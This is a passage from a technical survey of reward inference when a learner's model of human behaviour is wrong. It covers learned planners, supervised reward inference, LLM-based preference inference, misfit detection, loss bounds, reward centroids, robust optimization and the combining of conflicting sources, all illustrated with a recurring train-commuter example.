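The tests used random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. The six demonstrators were an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a shortsighted planner, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one that underestimated it. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The learner received 8,000 policies, and the first method also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning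 optimally with the inferred rewards.

| How the learner modeled the demonstrator | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
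| Exact planner, assuming near-optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner led to 98% of the maximum reward and the learned ones to about 87%. The other results support the conclusion only for demonstrators without noise, where learning the planner was no better on average than assuming optimality, while exact planning added nine percentage points. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did much worse than either learned one because it assigned too low a probability to mistakes. An exact planner that accounted for this noise might have done well in both cases, but they did not report one.

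The second method depended on the assumption of near-optimality. Without the initial training on optimal agents, its average score fell from 86% to 3%. But this version was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do after the walls in their grid moved, so anyone choosing between these methods by their predictions would have chosen the one with nearly useless rewards. The version without initial training predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version with it and 26% for the exact planner, although the planner's inferred rewards were by far the best for this demonstrator. Accuracy is a rough measure here because several actions are often equally good.

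Assuming near-optimality can also mislead. In the commuter's case, it favors the explanation that the commuter is fully rational and prefers the slow train. The learner in the grids was less able to make this mistake because its rewards depended only on location, so it couldn't directly reward particular actions. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have different biases in different tasks, in which case a planner learned in one task could be wrong in another.

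### Learning rewards without a planner

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the planner and train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behavior, using examples of behavior paired with known rewards. On the same grid benchmark, their method matched or beat the first method of Shah and colleagues for every type of demonstrator.

The method also worked with behavior that no ordinary planner would produce. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrator only gestured toward the goal without touching the object. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

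Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the true rewards among people who behave in the observed way. Suppose that, among commuters in the training data who always take the slow train, 70% prefer it by 2, while the other 30% prefer the fast train by 2 but are impatient. The learner will infer that the slow train is better by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, which is the best estimate for a new slow-train commuter from the same population. In a population where 90% of such commuters are impatient, the slow train is worse by 1.6 on average, but the learner would still infer that it is better by 0.8. The learner no longer needs a correct behavioral model, but it needs training data in which behavior and rewards are related in the same way as in the people it will serve.

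The method also needs a lot of known rewards. In the experiments, the learner usually had 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each. With deliberately misleading demonstrations of the pick-up task, it closed 78% of the distance using this much data, but only 2% using 80 tasks with 100 labels each. When the labels didn't cover every region that a policy might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers knew the true rewards.

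### Models trained on human choices

Psychologists have much larger records of real behavior. The Psych-101 dataset contains 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In 2025, Binz and colleagues used it to train Centaur, a language model that predicts what participants will do. Centaur outperformed specialized psychological models at predicting the behavior of people whose data weren't used in training.

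In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data. In experiments covered by the training data, the eight models they compared in most detail gave new participants' actual choices a typical probability of 58% to 60%. In 18 new experiments, the range was 36% to 45%. Only three of the 14 models did better on the new experiments than an ordinary language model with 14 billion parameters and no training on Psych-101. A learner that relied on such a model in an unfamiliar situation could therefore have a badly misspecified model of people without detecting the error.

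These tests measure how well a model predicts choices, not how well it infers rewards. Even perfect predictions would give the learner only the person's policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already has. To infer a reward, the learner needs to know how the person would act under each candidate reward. Psychology experiments may provide some of this information, because many pay participants according to stated rules, much like the grid tasks with known rewards. But participants may also want to finish quickly or avoid boredom, so the payment isn't their whole reward function.

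Some researchers ask a language model how likely an action would be under each possible goal, then apply Bayes' rule. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) does this to infer which restaurants an agent prefers from its movements, and *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) does so to infer what a human partner is trying to build. Both systems only have to distinguish among candidate goals or preferences, which is much easier than inferring an unrestricted reward function. The restaurant study also compares its results with those of an exact Bayesian observer. Agreement would show that the language model reasons consistently, but not that its assumptions about people are correct. *AutoToM* (2025) automatically revises which beliefs and goals its model of a person includes, but it still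 assumes that the person acts rationally given them.

That assumption may also be present in language models. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked language models to predict people's choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. For people's real choices, that correlation was only 0.48. A learner that used these predictions would read too much into people's mistakes, as would one that assumes too high a β.

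Liu and colleagues also tested how language models infer preferences, by showing them which set of objects a person had chosen and asking what the person preferred. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. But people also tend to assume that others are more rational than they really are, so this agreement doesn't show that the inferred preferences were correct. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better. However, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant consistently makes it match human behavior less closely. A model without that training may therefore be a better starting point for a learner.

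Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming one specific bias. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) is a recent example. Its model infers how much a player in a game cares about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It simultaneously estimates how strongly the player discounts the future, how often they look only one step ahead, how precisely they choose, and how often they repeat an earlier action or choose without regard to value.

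The players were language models instructed to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. Estimating their preferences and mistakes together predicted new choices better than assuming they planned optimally, and a model fitted to one game also helped predict choices in others. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, though they varied between games and between language models. The instructions are only a rough check, because a language model told to care about the environment may not act as if it does. A similar test with people would need independent evidence of what they want.

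## Inferring rewards under several candidate models

A learner can consider several behavioral models at once, or use assumptions weak enough to fit many of them. It still has to start from some candidates or assumptions, because behavior alone can't determine both the reward and the model.

### Averaging over models

Bayes' rule extends to several models if the learner treats the model m as another unknown:

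P(R, m | data) ∝ P(R, m) × P(a₁ | s₁, R, m) × P(a₂ | s₂, R, m) × …

Adding up the results over all models gives the probability of each reward function. Evans and colleagues did this when they jointly inferred people's preferences and how they discount future rewards.

Suppose the slow train leaves South first, and the commuter takes it on 22 of 25 mornings. The learner considers two possible rewards and two models of the commuter. The fast train is better than the slow one by 2 under one reward and worse by 2 under the other. In the preference model, the commuter is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The haste model is the same, except that whichever train leaves first seems better to the commuter than it is by 4. All four combinations of reward and model start out equally likely.

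| Model | Better train | Chance of taking the slow train when it leaves first | Chance of taking it when the fast train leaves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Fast | 12% | 12% |
| Preference | Slow | 88% | 88% |
| Haste | Fast | 88% | 0.2% |
| Haste | Slow | 99.8% | 12% |

The 25 mornings practically rule out the first and last rows. The other two rows have a probability of 50% each. They predict the same choices on mornings of this kind, so more of these mornings can't separate them, but a morning when the fast train leaves first can. If the commuter takes the fast train that morning, the odds become 8 to 1 that they prefer it and had just been hasty, and a second such morning raises the odds to 70 to 1. If they take the slow train, the odds become 356 to 1 that they prefer the slow one.

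This works because the learner assumes that the reward depends only on the type of train. Otherwise, it couldn't distinguish the hasty commuter from one who enjoys boarding whichever train leaves first, because both would act exactly the same way.

Averaging also assumes that one candidate model describes the person throughout. Abels and colleagues relax this assumption by building two ways of planning into a single model. Their parameter ω is the probability that a player looks only one step ahead in a given decision, so a player can plan further ahead in some decisions than in others.

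### Confidence when every candidate is wrong

Now suppose the commuter prefers the fast train by 2 but tends to board at the nearer platform, which the slow train always uses. They take the slow train 88% of the time, whichever train leaves first. The learner observes eight mornings on which the fast train leaves first, and the commuter takes the slow one on seven of them. The learner's predictions are then perfect, but it wrongly infers, at odds of about 10¹⁷ to 1, that the commuter prefers the slow train.

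A posterior can also become confident when no candidate predicts well. Suppose a learner has only the preference model, and the commuter picks a train at random. The odds that the slow train is better rise by a factor of e² each time the commuter takes it and fall by the same factor each time the commuter takes the fast train. Over 100 mornings, one train will typically lead by about 10 choices, which gives odds of 485 million to 1 in its favor. There is about a 76% chance that the odds for one train or the other exceed 1,000 to 1.

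### Detecting that no hypothesis fits

A learner that also infers β can avoid the second mistake. Suppose the random commuter takes the slow train on 54 of the 100 mornings. A learner with β fixed at 1 computes odds of 8.9 million to 1 that the slow train is better. But β = 0 makes the same choices more than 10¹⁵ times as likely, and if β is 0, the choices contain no information about which train is better. A learner that infers β therefore keeps the probability that the slow train is better close to 50%.

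*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to detect when a person cares about something that a robot's reward function can't express. The robot keeps a joint belief about β and a vector θ, which has one weight for each feature the robot knows about. The norm of θ is fixed, since otherwise doubling θ and halving β would give the same predictions, and the size of β would be meaningless. If β is probably low whatever θ is, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the person's behavior well. The robot can then ask for clarification, ignore the input, or average over β, which leaves its belief about θ close to the prior.

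In the first experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations were each enough for the robot to infer the right weights, with a high β. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, the robot's belief was spread almost evenly over all weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

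Two other tests were less successful. When the person was in a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the people who demonstrated those paths cared about the laptop. In the other test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The ideal path by the robot's measure went straight down and then along the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration could therefore leave the robot unsure of the goal even though it knew about the right feature, and it became sure only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

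Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot has to respond immediately, so it uses a quick estimate of β:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u⋆‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u⋆ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the weight the person gives to effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so it gives a high β̂. Turning the cup upright may also lower it a little, but most of the effort goes into rotating the cup, which the robot has no feature for, so β̂ is low and the robot changes its weights less.

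Another 12 people corrected this robot and one with a fixed β. When the correction concerned a missing feature, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the desired movement (p = 0.001). When the robots had the feature, they did not differ significantly. Participants' ratings of unwanted changes differed significantly between the robots (p = 0.005), but their ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted did not (p = 0.35). This is understandable, because the method prevents the robot from learning something false but doesn't supply the missing feature.

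A low β may mean that the person is clumsy, cares about a missing feature, or follows a different behavioral model, and β alone can't be used to tell which. A wrong reward can also produce a high β. The commuter who boards at the nearer platform, for example, perfectly fits a preference for the slow train, with β = 1. Bobu and colleagues expect such false explanations to be more common when the robot has more hypotheses, and they suggest collecting more varied input.

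### Keeping every reward that fits weak assumptions

Bounds on demonstrators' losses, as in the method from Kim and colleagues, can take the place of a list of behavioral models. A reward function r is in the set that fits these bounds if there are values v(s) such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every state and action, and

(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − rₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

Here s₀ is the starting state, rₖ is the demonstrator's discounted average reward per step, and εₖ bounds their loss. The first condition ensures that v is at least the optimal value, and the second limits how far the demonstrator falls short of it. Both are linear in r and v, so standard linear programming can search the set.

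Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set shrinks or stays the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if the new bound is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators tried, and α is the share of time the new one spends on other pairs. With n = 100 and α = 0.2, this guarantee requires a bound below 0.002. Kim and colleagues scale the rewards of all state-action pairs to add up to 1, which makes typical losses small too, so this requirement is less strict than it seems.

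In a test with a language model, each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The inferred scores were higher for the correct response than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy IRL. Scoring every response the same would have given 50%.

If the bounds are valid, the set contains the true reward, whether the losses came from a habit, a false belief or a bias. If a bound is too low, the learner may not detect the error, because the set is never empty. It always contains the reward that is the same for every action.

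### Choosing one reward from the set

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes using the average, or centroid, of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. It assumes a single demonstrator and a known behavioral model, which still leaves many possible rewards. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the best policy for the average reward also has the lowest average regret across the set.

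The average depends on where one cuts off the set, which is otherwise infinite. A common choice is to allow all rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They instead limit the values and advantages that a reward leads to, which removes this bias in the original environment. The centroids then have simple formulas, up to scaling and adding a constant:

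| Behavioral model | Centroid for action a in a visited state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the demonstrator takes a, otherwise 0 |
| Maximum causal entropy | ln π(a given s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | ln π(a given s) − ln π(most common action given s) |

If a Boltzmann-rational commuter takes the fast train from South on 88% of mornings, the centroid is 0 for the fast train and −2 for the slow one. This centroid is β times the advantage function, so it is less useful when the environment changes, like the advantages that Knox and colleagues studied.

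In simulated grids, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the arrow actions, so that "right" moved the agent left. The policies based on the centroids still tended to repeat the demonstrated actions. Repeating them makes sense if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves, but not if the demonstrator wanted to reach a place on the right.

### Cautious optimization

A learner can also keep many rewards and look for a policy that does acceptably under most of them. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximizes

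λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return in the worst cases)

where both averages are over the posterior distribution of rewards. The worst cases are, for example, the 5% of rewards under which the policy does worst. With λ = 1 the learner ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases.

Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that the commuter's rewards for the fast train, the bus and the slow train are (2, 1, 0). It gives the other 5% to (−10, −1, 0), which might be the rewards if the commuter panics in crowded trains.

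| Option | Average return | Return in the worst 5% | Chosen when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast train | 1.4 | −10 | Above 0.95 |
| Bus | 0.9 | −1 | Between 0.53 and 0.95 |
| Slow train | 0 | 0 | Below 0.53 |

Choosing the bus lowers the reward by 0.5 on average but avoids most of the possible harm. The data don't determine λ, so someone has to decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory machine that becomes riskier to leave alone as it ages. When the method ignored risk, its policy never replaced parts. When it considered only the worst 1% of cases, its policy sometimes replaced them in the middle of the machine's life and always at the end. Intermediate settings slightly reduced the average return but greatly improved returns in the worst cases.

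In a second version of the method, the learner compares each policy's return with the demonstrator's. In a grid where a single demonstration had avoided red cells, this version's most cautious policy avoided red completely, while policies with a higher λ took shortcuts through it. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* explains that this version imitates the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain but can do better than the demonstrator where the posterior leaves little uncertainty.

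*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) also shows that the approach works with another measure of risk, which is smoother and so easier to optimize.

In the grid test, both versions beat maximum entropy IRL and a purely worst-case method. However, Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the same posterior that their method optimizes, so the test can't show what happens when the posterior is wrong. They state that the method "does not guarantee safety". If the posterior odds of the true reward are 1 to 10¹⁷, as they are for the commuter who boards at the nearer platform, that reward has practically no effect on the worst 5%.

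### Combining sources that conflict

A learner may have several sources of information about the same person, each with its own model. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say this to impress her friends, or she may eat cake because she gives in to temptation. Abels and colleagues found a similar conflict in language models, whose answers on standard preference tests did not consistently predict their behavior in games.

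Multiplying the probabilities, as Bayes' rule requires for independent sources, can give absurd results if one of the models is wrong. Suppose Alice's statement has a probability of 0.9 if she prefers toast, 0.02 if she prefers pasta and 0.0001 if she prefers cake. Her eating habits have the same probabilities, but with toast and cake swapped. If the three foods start out equally likely, the learner concludes that she probably prefers pasta (69%), which neither source suggests.

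Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead mix the behavior produced by each source's reward function. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with two reward functions, one inferred from each source. It picks a random proportion b and simulates a set of trajectories, with a share b from an agent pursuing the first reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the second. It then uses maximum causal entropy IRL to find a single reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution over rewards.

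They proved that optimizing any reward in this distribution earns at least as much true reward as optimizing the worse of the two original rewards. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the same noisy planner optimizes all the rewards. It works because each new policy has feature totals that lie between those of the two original policies.

In a simulated kitchen, both sources strongly favored either cake or toast and slightly favored pasta. MIRD led the agent to make dough, which is useful for cake and toast but not for pasta. With MIRD-IF, a variant that also mixes the sources' weights feature by feature, the agent left the flour alone in case Alice wanted pasta. MIRD-IF is more likely to include the true reward, but it gives the agent less guidance. Both methods are slow because every sample requires a full run of IRL.

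### Guarantees when no candidate model is right

| Method | What it still guarantees |
|---|---|
| Averaging over models | Nothing about the reward |
| Misfit detection | Nothing, though it stays near the prior if every hypothesis fits badly |
| Bounds on losses | The true reward is in the set, if the bounds are valid |
| Centroid | Nothing about the reward |
| Cautious optimization | Nothing about rewards that the posterior excludes |
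| MIRD | A result no worse than that of the worse source |

The guarantees for bounds and for MIRD don't depend on a correct behavioral model, but they are limited. A set that contains the true reward may also contain very bad rewards, and both of MIRD's sources may be bad.

Considering more models doesn't by itself solve the problem of slightly wrong dynamics or discount factors in any of these methods. If two rewards produce the same behavior, no analysis of that behavior can distinguish them. Skalse and Abate also proved that if the correct model leaves too much ambiguity to identify the optimal policies or the policy order, a wrong model can't guarantee identifying them either.

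A Bayesian learner can make large canceling terms improbable by assuming in its prior that large rewards are unlikely. If the prior for each reward is a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, a reward of 100 is e⁵⁰ times less likely than a reward of 0.

Kim and colleagues also limit the size of rewards, but their conditions use the assumed τ and γ. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most 0.02 for any action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best possible average reward changes by at most 0.9 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.1) = 0.09. Adding 0.09 to every bound would keep the true reward in the set but would also admit more wrong ones. The wider bounds would not guarantee a small STARC distance, because dividing a reward by 1,000 makes its canceling terms small without changing how it ranks policies.

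The Boltzmann centroid resists these errors because it assigns a reward of 0 to the demonstrator's most common action in each state and a negative reward to less common ones. The most common actions are therefore optimal whatever τ and γ the planner assumes, but the resulting policy only imitates the demonstrator's usual behavior.

Demonstrations from several environments can remove some of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone if each resolves something the other doesn't. They suggest using several environments because most kinds of data have similar ambiguity within one environment. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough. The paper's algorithm chooses the dynamics in which another demonstration would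 be most informative, and in experiments it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

Suppose the fast train arrives at platform 1 half the time under one timetable and 80% of the time under another. A reward of X at platform 1 and −X at platform 2 averages to zero under the first timetable but adds 0.6X on average under the second. If the commuter's choices are the same under both, X must be close to zero. With data from both timetables, small errors in the assumed odds have little effect on the inferred X. For example, suppose X is 5, the fast train is worth 2 apart from this reward, and the true odds under the first timetable are 51% to 49%. A learner that assumes equal odds infers an X of 4.8.

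Variation can also expose a wrong behavioral model. If the railway moved the slow train to the farther platform for a few weeks, the commuter who boards at the nearer platform would switch to the fast train. A stable preference for the slow train would then no longer explain their choices.
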